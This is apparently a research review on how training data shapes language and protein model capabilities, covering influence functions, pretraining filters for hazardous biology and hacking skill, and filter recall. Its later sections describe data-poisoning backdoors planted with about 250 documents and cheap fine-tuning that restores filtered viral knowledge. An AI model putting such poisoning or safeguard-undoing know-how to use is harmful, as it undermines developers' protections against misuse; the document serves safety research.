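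For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have more than 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the calculation feasible by approximating H separately for each layer. They applied this method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched millions of 512-token passages.

Single passages had little effect. In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight prompts whose scores the researchers plotted had a passage with an influence above 1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the passages searched supplied 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. But that 1% was tens of thousands of passages, so these answers didn't depend on just a handful.

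The kind of passage that was influential changed with model size. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, an influential passage for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips on an elevator, while one for the largest was a worked calculation of how many friends each member of a group has. When the prompt was a Python program for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list, one of the most influential passages for the largest model was the same algorithm in Java. For simple factual prompts, though, the most influential passages often contained the required fact, whatever the model's size.

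### Facts and reasoning compared

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual recall with reasoning. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems each. The problems involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. For each answer, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, by their estimated influence on it.

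| | Factual questions | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, larger model | 30% | 0% |
| Average influence per document, relative to the information in the answer | Higher | Lower |
| Similar documents influential for other questions of the same type | Mostly no | Often yes |

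The sample did contain answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, which a search found in documents outside the top 500. The most influential documents tended to show how to solve such problems. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others with different numbers. To check whether this was only because the prompts looked alike, Ruis and colleagues tried similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared. They found that the format of the worked steps explained some of the overlap, but the procedure explained most.

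Some documents influenced reasoning answers much more than others, although each document mattered less in absolute terms than it did for facts. In the larger model, the highest-ranked documents supplied a slightly greater share of the positive influence for mathematical problems than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that facts may draw on more documents because a model has to encounter a fact repeatedly to memorize it.

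The sample also covered only part of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, especially because the documents they found were clearly relevant. A more serious problem is that influence functions estimate small changes around the finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss events such as the formation of a complex internal mechanism. Influence functions might therefore identify documents that refined a skill but miss those from which the model first learned it.

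These methods don't reliably find the sources of facts either. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a test in which a related method was worse than a word-matching search at finding passages that state a given fact. The figures of 55% and 30% may therefore understate how much the models relied on documents containing the answer. That would make the contrast with reasoning larger, but it also makes the exact numbers less trustworthy.

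Training experiments provide more direct evidence that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained on abstract, rule-generated data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, but it improved the models' later learning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of rule-generated data improved different abilities. A model can therefore learn part of a skill from text that seems unrelated to that skill.

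Procedures also help models when they appear only in the prompt. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared giving models relevant definitions, formulas and theorems with giving them advice on how to break down the problem and check the answer. Both improved results, but the advice generally helped more.

### Rare numbers and rare versions of a task

A model that has fully learned a procedure should be as accurate on rare inputs as on common ones. Early language models often weren't. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of small numbers after two worked examples. It got 36% right overall. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth in the training data than when it was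 among the least frequent tenth. On addition, it got 88% right overall, and the difference was 17 points.

Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in GPT-J-6B's training corpus. The model had probably memorized many products or learned shortcuts that worked for particular numbers. But Razeghi and colleagues reported only a correlation, and common numbers may be easier to multiply for other reasons, such as being round. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers vanished when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight worked examples, it scored 99.6% regardless of the number's frequency. Frequency therefore seems to stop mattering once a model has a procedure it can carry out reliably.

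Rare versions of a task caused similar trouble in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where the models of the time did substantially better on the common version of all seven tasks tested. One task was decoding a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Internet users often hide text with a shift of 13, while a shift of 12 is rare. The procedure is the same, so a person who can undo one shift can easily undo the other.

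Models that reason before answering are much less sensitive to this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated five of these comparisons with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It scored similarly on the common and rare versions. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time using the first letter of each word and 99.9% of the time using the second.

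Task frequency did have some effect on harder problems. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order was less accurate than normal sorting when every word began with "i". The cipher with a shift of 12 was also harder than the usual one when the hidden message was improbable. The probability of the message had an even larger effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

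On some tasks, o1-preview was almost equally accurate on the common and rare versions but used far more reasoning tokens for the rare one. It could evidently work out what it hadn't practised much by reasoning for longer. These results are two years old and current reasoning models are far stronger, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. But the results do show that rarity can make a skill slower or less reliable without preventing a model from learning it.

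### Recognizing rare things

Recognizing objects in pictures, though seemingly a general skill, depends heavily on experience with each object. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that match pictures with text or generate pictures from descriptions. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data, including only examples where both the picture and its caption matched the concept. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency brought roughly the same gain in performance, much as Kandpal and colleagues had found for facts.

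The trend could have arisen because common concepts are more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check, Udandarao and colleagues examined a model trained without the 50 million samples, out of 200 million, that were most similar to the test pictures. It performed much worse overall, but the relationship with frequency remained.

They also collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for stronger models, as each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. Knowing how to recognize birds in general helps a model notice a kingbird's features, but not which name goes with them, because that link is as arbitrary as a person's birth date.

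### A general skill from unlearned rare examples

Many rare items together can also teach a skill that isn't about any of them. Language models can learn a new word or rule from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to study where this ability comes from.

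The data came from a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labeled characters, followed by one that the network had to label. In most sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could either remember its label from earlier training or copy it from the current sequence. To test copying, the researchers used new characters with newly assigned labels.

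With only 100 kinds of character, the network mostly memorized the labels. When Chan and colleagues increased the number to 1,600, which made each kind rarer, the network became better at copying labels and worse at remembering them. Memorizing 1,600 labels takes much longer, while copying works the same way for all of them. The long tail had this effect only when rare characters also tended to recur within a sequence, as an unusual name does within a news article.

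When all characters were equally common, the network didn't become good at both memorizing characters and using the sequence for unfamiliar ones. It did when the characters' frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, as word frequencies in many languages roughly do. It then memorized the ten most common characters but never the rare ones, on which its accuracy was no better than chance without help from the sequence.

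In this experiment, the rare characters together produced a useful skill even though the network didn't learn any of them individually. Removing a single rare character would presumably have made no difference, but removing most of them would have weakened the skill. The experiment used small networks and artificial sequences, so it doesn't establish how much of the in-context learning in today's models arises the same way.

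### Rare languages and programming languages

Using a language requires both arbitrary facts and general procedures. A model can learn the Pashto word for "bridge", or the name of the sorting function in an obscure programming language, only from text in or about that language, because it can't infer them from English or Python. But it can learn arithmetic, or the steps of a binary search, from documents in any language.

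The Java passage that influenced a Python program is an example of this sharing. Grosse and colleagues also translated a prompt into Korean and Turkish and found that influence across languages was stronger in larger models. Even for facts, Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents containing the answer to an English question were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese.

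The transfer is incomplete, however. When Aijaz and colleagues tested Gemma 4 12B on the same facts in both languages, it recalled more of them in English than in Arabic. Procedures don't always carry over either, as the errors on reasoning questions in African American Vernacular English show.

Models may struggle with a niche programming language even where it closely resembles a common one. *Embers of Autoregression* cites a 2023 study in which Wu and colleagues told models to assume that Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The models did worse than under the normal rule. They could make the same mistakes in a language that differs from Python in such details, because they have had far more practice with Python's conventions. Giving a model the language's manual would supply the missing facts, but the model would still have to override its Python habits.

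### Which skills behave like facts?

A skill depends on rare examples, as a fact does, when it requires information that a model can't work out from other text. Vocabulary, the commands of an obscure program and the names of rare birds are information of this kind. Arithmetic also depends on them if a model has memorized results instead of learning to calculate. Performance on these skills rises with the number of relevant examples, and a model may learn nothing from too few.

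Skills such as sorting, calculating and copying from a prompt differ from facts because a model can learn them from text on almost any subject. The evidence for this is reasonably good for simple mathematics but weaker for complex skills. Ruis and colleagues estimated which documents mattered for reasoning but didn't retrain a model without those documents, whereas Kandpal and colleagues did this for facts.

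Most specialist work requires both skills and facts. To repair an old machine, for example, a model needs a method for narrowing down the fault, which it could learn from thousands of documents about cars, computers or medicine. It may also need a pressure setting that appears in only one manual. A model that wasn't trained on that manual could reason well about the fault and still get the repair wrong.

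## How much dangerous capability comes from a small part of the data?

Dangerous capabilities usually combine facts and skills. A person who wanted to misuse biology, for example, would need laboratory skills, sound judgement and specialist knowledge that few documents contain. If a model can learn that knowledge only from those few documents, its developers could leave them out of the training data with little effect on its other capabilities.

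Researchers have tested this by removing a hazardous part of the training data and training a new model on the rest. They often measure proxy knowledge, meaning harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, so they can be fairly open about their data and results.

### A filter for hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed experiment of this kind on language models. Researchers from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a final phase with more specialist and instructional material. One model used the full corpus and the others used filtered versions. The researchers kept the model design, settings and number of tokens the same, so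 the filtering should explain any large difference between the models.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained to distinguish papers on those topics from general biology and other text. Searching for words takes so little computation that filtering more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

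The researchers used the classifier only in the final phase of training. In the main phase, they deleted every document the word search caught, or 8.42% of the total. In the final phase, their stricter filter again deleted everything the search caught (9.36%), while their milder one deleted only what the classifier also rejected (4.96%). The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents it checked, so the word search alone probably deletes a lot of harmless text. The knowledge that the filtered models lack came from at most 8 or 9% of the documents, and probably from far fewer, but we can't get a more precise figure from this experiment.

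### Testing knowledge without answer shortcuts

The researchers measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of about 1,200 four-choice questions. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so a model that knew no biology could come close to that score by learning to pick the longest answer.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The second, with 1,076 questions, leaves the options out of the prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length. To get a question right, the model has to assign the correct answer the highest probability of the four without being able to compare them.

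When the prompt left out the answer options, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. EleutherAI's plain-language summary, *Deep Ignorance*, describes the best results on WMDP-Bio as near chance. The version without options is probably the better measure of knowledge, because manipulating the models' internal activity to draw out hidden knowledge raised scores only on the multiple-choice version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

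Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. The researchers tested them on 53 subjects outside biology from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The milder filter caused no notable loss, and the stricter one lowered MMLU scores slightly. EleutherAI reports that the researchers were surprised that deleting so much text had so little effect, and that they now think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. However, the models were weaker than other open models of their size, so these tests might miss damage to more advanced abilities.

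O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false statements about the unwanted topics to the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false text shouldn't teach correct facts, they suspect it made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, a model can score higher even on a carefully designed test without knowing more about the subject.

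### Further training and facts in the prompt

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, so its safeguards have to keep working after further training. The researchers trained their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics. The models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Unlearning methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed much sooner. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid their effects. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged, presumably because these models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

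O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the WMDP tests and their datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material may be much harder to collect.

Filtering removed hazardous facts from the models' knowledge but left most of their ability to understand and apply those facts when the prompt included them. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

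A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to use any hazardous facts that are public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much the model adds. They also see a benefit for companies that keep their models' parameters private. Such a company could train a model without the hazardous facts and then give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of them.

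### A smaller reduction at Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They compared pairs of models, one trained with the filter and one without, both from scratch and on the same number of examples.

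At the chosen threshold, the filter lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, or a third. The filter caused no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU, or the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU.

This result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had learned little of the material, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. They also chose a threshold that avoided measurable harm to useful abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much rather than too little. The questions came from the WMDP tests, and models can use shortcuts to answer some of the biology questions, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may not reflect knowledge.

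Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still fail on a real corpus. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. A classifier based on the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on these, at 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check what the small model flagged. Models trained on the corpus filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A finer filter, such as Rathi and Radford's token-by-token one, might do better.

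### Removing viral proteins

Neither study shows how small a share of the data is enough to support a capability, because O'Brien and colleagues removed a lot of harmless text and Chen and colleagues did not publish the share they removed. A study of protein models is more precise because biologists have already labelled most of the data by species.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting letters that researchers have hidden. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models on about 49.5 million sequences, each of which stands for a group of similar proteins. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SecureBio and other organizations, used the design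 of an existing family of models called ESM-2. They tested four filters, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.113% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.264% |
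| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.878% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers measured each model's loss on viral proteins that it had not trained on. They also had the models predict how mutations would affect a protein and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no relationship. These are the effects of removing all viral proteins:

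| Model size (parameters) | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

For the largest model, the increase in loss means that it typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower. It also became 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when the chain folds. For mutations, the changes were statistically significant only in the two largest models.

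The filtered models' loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models' at every size. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation for non-viral mutations by about 0.23 with or without the filter. For viral mutations, it rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it.

Up to 3 billion parameters, filtering worked better on larger models. Filtered models did get better at viral proteins as they grew, so they could infer some of the missing information from the remaining data, but the unfiltered models improved faster. The smallest models had learned so little about viruses that removing the viral data made hardly any difference, as with the rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' removal experiment.

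Rathi and Radford found that, in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering has a larger effect on larger models. The largest models today are about a thousand times that size, so the trend may not continue. It could reverse if a model became able to infer most of the removed information.

Longer training also widened the gap. For the 650-million-parameter model with the broadest filter, the increase in viral loss rose from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, when training ended. (These figures and those in the table come from different sets of test proteins.) The original ESM-2 training ran for 500,000 steps, so the experiment may understate the effect on a fully trained model. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are less certain.

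### One viral family and most of the loss

In the model with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter, which removed the virus families that infect humans, raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viruses and similar proteins raised it by 0.161, so removing 42 times as much data had only about 1.6 times the effect.

Most of the increase in loss came from an even smaller part of the corpus. When the researchers removed all viruses from the training data of the 3-billion-parameter model, one viral family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The next family accounted for less than 7%. The top family supplied 18% of the viral test sequences, which explains only part of its share of the increase. It had about 12,700 sequences in the training corpus, or one in every 3,900.

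The unfiltered model predicted this family best, with an average loss of 1.05, compared with 1.64 for its second-best family. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, so it does the most damage where the unfiltered model is strongest. The figures imply that filtering raised the loss on this family by roughly 0.7, to about 1.8, which is close to the unfiltered model's loss on its second-best family. Without direct examples, the filtered model evidently relied on patterns common to many proteins, and it predicted this family little better than other viruses.

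Maiwald and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern across 30 families. Filtering tended to harm predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted better, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Part of this correlation could have arisen by chance, because if a family's test sequences happened to suit the unfiltered model, its predictions would look better and the harm from filtering would look larger. To avoid this, they measured the unfiltered model's ability on one half of each family's sequences and the harm on the other half.

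The average effect is therefore misleading for most viruses. In the mutation tests, the main family was the only one where the researchers could be confident that filtering hurt performance. The correlation for that family fell by 0.342, while for two other families it fell by less than 0.02. These small drops may only reflect that the unfiltered model was also bad at those families, so they don't show that the model could do without the data. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, so filtering the training data of a stronger design might have a larger effect across more families.

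This is good evidence that a tiny part of a corpus can support a distinct capability. The evidence is strongest for the family that lost the most, although the researchers never removed that family alone. In their tests of 650-million-parameter models, narrow filters mainly affected the families they removed and generally had little effect on others. The models seem to have learned each family largely from its own sequences.

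### Eighty dollars to restore the loss

Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins cost between $47 and $79 of computing time for the 3-billion-parameter model, and much less for the smaller models. The training slightly worsened performance on other proteins, at least in the 650-million-parameter model.

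Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the training runs against the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50, so both safeguards are cheap to attack for someone who has the right data. The protein models recovered fully, while the language models were still behind after 10,000 steps. One likely reason is that the protein researchers used all the viral sequences they had removed, most of which are in public databases, and tested the models on proteins of the same kinds. O'Brien and colleagues used a limited set of papers, which may not have contained everything the unfiltered model learned from its much larger corpus.

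The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing data, and it applies to predicting proteins, not to causing harm. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Controlling the data looks more promising because the models relied so heavily on examples from the family in question.

### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of biological models already use this kind of filter. The training data of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, much like the second-narrowest filter in the protein study. The developers of ESM3-open, the public version of a protein model newer than ESM-2, removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data. They found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly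 worse for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues later found the same pattern with ESM-2.

The evidence on Evo 2 is less clear. Researchers have improved some of the relevant abilities through further training, but there is no unfiltered version to show how good the model would have been without the filter. Scale AI, SecureBio and their collaborators report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's internal layers despite the filter. If so, the model may have inferred it from data on related organisms. The protein study suggests that this is possible to a limited extent.

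These two models are exceptions. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that fewer than 3% of biological models had any safeguards, such as data filtering, risk evaluation or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried something similar for hacking in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), before releasing the model the company removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks where training rewards a model for succeeding. Moonshot kept the material on general programming.

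The effect was small. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

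A model can hardly exploit a software flaw by guessing, so the score expected from chance is close to zero. Removing the material therefore cut the score by about a tenth, compared with a third in Chen and colleagues' study. The released model kept 83% of the improvement over its predecessor. If each task either requires the removed material or doesn't, only about one in ten of the tasks that the unrestricted version solved required it. However, the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. When a score is this close to the maximum, a fairly large loss of skill may lower it by only a few points.

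Moonshot was also only trying to avoid releasing a model that was better at hacking than any other freely available model, and the released version does score below DeepSeek's. Removing as much hacking skill as possible would probably have meant losing some programming ability too.

The comparison may also not be a proper test of filtering a pretraining corpus. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, the base could already have learned from any hacking material in its original corpus, and the removals affected only the later training. The language and protein models in the other experiments started from random parameters, so they had no earlier knowledge.

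Kimi K3 may have been trained on little hacking material. NIST, the US standards agency, measured its score at 32% on ExploitBench, a different hacking test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason K3 did poorly at hacking but well on general tests. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with attacks, so a dataset of its models' answers would contain little about hacking. Neither the accusation nor the explanation has been proven. But if K3 did start with little hacking material, the jump to 81% is even stronger evidence that a model can acquire this skill through general training.

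### Why facts are easier to filter out than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. A particular experimental result often can't be inferred from other facts, so a model can't learn it if a filter removes the documents that state it.

Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to follow what the code does, notice where the programmer made a wrong assumption, and test its guess by running code. Programmers do all of this when they fix their own mistakes, so any training data that makes a model good at programming will also teach much of it. This fits Ruis and colleagues' findings on shared procedures in mathematics.

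Practice adds to the difference. A computer can check whether a program works, so a model can improve at programming through reinforcement learning even if nobody writes any new text. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro received substantially more of this training than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. Removing the hacking tasks leaves all the related practice in place. A model can't learn an arbitrary biological fact through this kind of practice.

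The protein study found a similar contrast within a single field. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of how a mutation affects a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how it affects the protein's function or the virus's growth. All proteins obey the same physics when they fold, so a model can learn much about stability from non-viral proteins. Effects on function and growth depend more on what the particular protein does, which a model may not be able to learn from other organisms' proteins. This difference between general rules and specific information would explain the result, though Maiwald and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with more transfer on some kinds of prediction than on others.

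But the tests exaggerate the contrast between biology and hacking. WMDP-Bio asks for facts and gives the model no sources, while Moonshot's test requires a model to complete a whole task. The models in *Deep Ignorance* regained most of their ability when the prompt included the relevant facts, so the filter left general skills largely intact in biology too. O'Brien and colleagues note that real misuse might depend on abilities their test doesn't measure, such as interpreting images or using tools. A model could learn some of these from text about harmless laboratory work. And in computer security, a filter should still be able to remove isolated facts, such as the details of one obscure program.

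Filtering has been least successful against general tendencies, such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggested that a model may need to recognize harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model doesn't need rare information to be rude, because it can learn the words and situations from ordinary conversation, novels and news reports.

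## What happens when a filter misses some of the material?

A filter that sorts hundreds of millions of documents will miss some of what it should remove. If a corpus contains 100,000 unwanted documents, a filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000 of them in the training data, and one with 99.9% recall leaves 100.

Raising a filter's recall usually lowers its precision. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at only 44% when its recall is 98%. If a dataset contained 100,000 unwanted documents, a filter with those rates would delete about 223,000 documents, of which 98,000 would be unwanted and 125,000 harmless.

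The effect of 2,000 leftover documents depends on whether a model responds to their share of the corpus or to their number. In a corpus ten times as large, the same filter would leave ten times as many documents but the same share. If the number matters, the filter has to catch a larger fraction of the unwanted documents as the corpus grows. To leave at most k out of U unwanted documents, it needs a recall of at least 1 − k/U. The table assumes that one document in a thousand is unwanted and that a developer can accept at most 250 leftovers.

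| Documents in corpus | Unwanted documents | Recall needed to leave 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | 99.75% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 99.975% |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 99.9975% |

### 250 documents in a small or a large corpus

The figure of 250 comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to give a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus.

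Models of every size acquired the backdoor when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor was about equally strong in the smallest and largest models, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

The larger corpora were used to train larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, so model size could have made up for dilution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the same share of planted text in a corpus of the same size had a stronger effect on larger models. But Souly and colleagues also trained each of the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of ordinary text, and the backdoor hardly changed. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the number of planted examples again determined the attack's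 success, even as they raised the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Ordinary examples can even strengthen the effect of a small set of unusual ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name long out of use. This hardly changed the models. After the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the models wrote like people from the 19th century in more than 70% of their replies to Michael, even on other subjects. The contrast apparently tied the odd answers to the name Michael rather than to questions about birds.

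The number of unusual examples still mattered. When 100 of the old names were used instead of 600, with the total number of examples unchanged, the figure for one of the models was about 8%. The added examples also had to resemble the unusual ones, and unrelated text weakened the effect. Most of a web corpus is unrelated to any given leftover document, so this strengthening is probably uncommon in pretraining.

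### Why a trigger is easier to learn than a subject

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and didn't establish whether more complex ones need more documents. More complex ones probably do. The gibberish backdoor is a single rule, and all 250 planted documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, taught it. A subject such as medicine consists of many thousands of facts and skills, and 2,000 leftover documents would mostly teach different ones.

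For facts, the number of missed documents that state each fact should therefore matter more than the total number missed. If a filter misses 2% of documents at random, a fact stated in n documents has a 0.98ⁿ chance of being removed completely.

| Documents stating the fact | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

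Such a filter would remove most rare facts completely, while widely repeated facts would survive. Many moderately common facts would be left with about ten documents each, which was usually too few for the largest BLOOM model to learn them.

Real filters, however, miss documents systematically rather than at random. A filter makes the same decision about every copy of a text, and it may miss a whole category of documents, such as those in a language its makers didn't test. If a fact appears only in that category, every document containing it would stay in the training data.

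The results on planted documents seem to conflict with the mixing thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for biographies, below which even thousands of exposures taught a model almost nothing. They found a similar threshold for a skill, calculating the slope of a line. Their knapsack argument suggests how both results could be right. One simple rule takes up hardly any of a model's capacity, so it can be worth learning even when its share of the training data is far too low for hundreds of thousands of biographies. If so, the number of missed documents would matter more when they all teach the same simple thing, and their share of the training data would matter more when they cover a broad subject.

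### Medical words in non-medical documents

A filter that judges whole documents can also miss unwanted material scattered through them, such as the stray French phrases in English pages from which GPT-2 learned some French. Rathi and Radford found medical text scattered similarly through FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus they used in their experiments. Only about 23% of its documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than 10% medical, and the remaining 40% had a small amount. A document filter must either keep the documents with a small amount and let the medical passages through, or delete them and lose a lot of harmless text. The documents that their own document filter removed were only about half medical.

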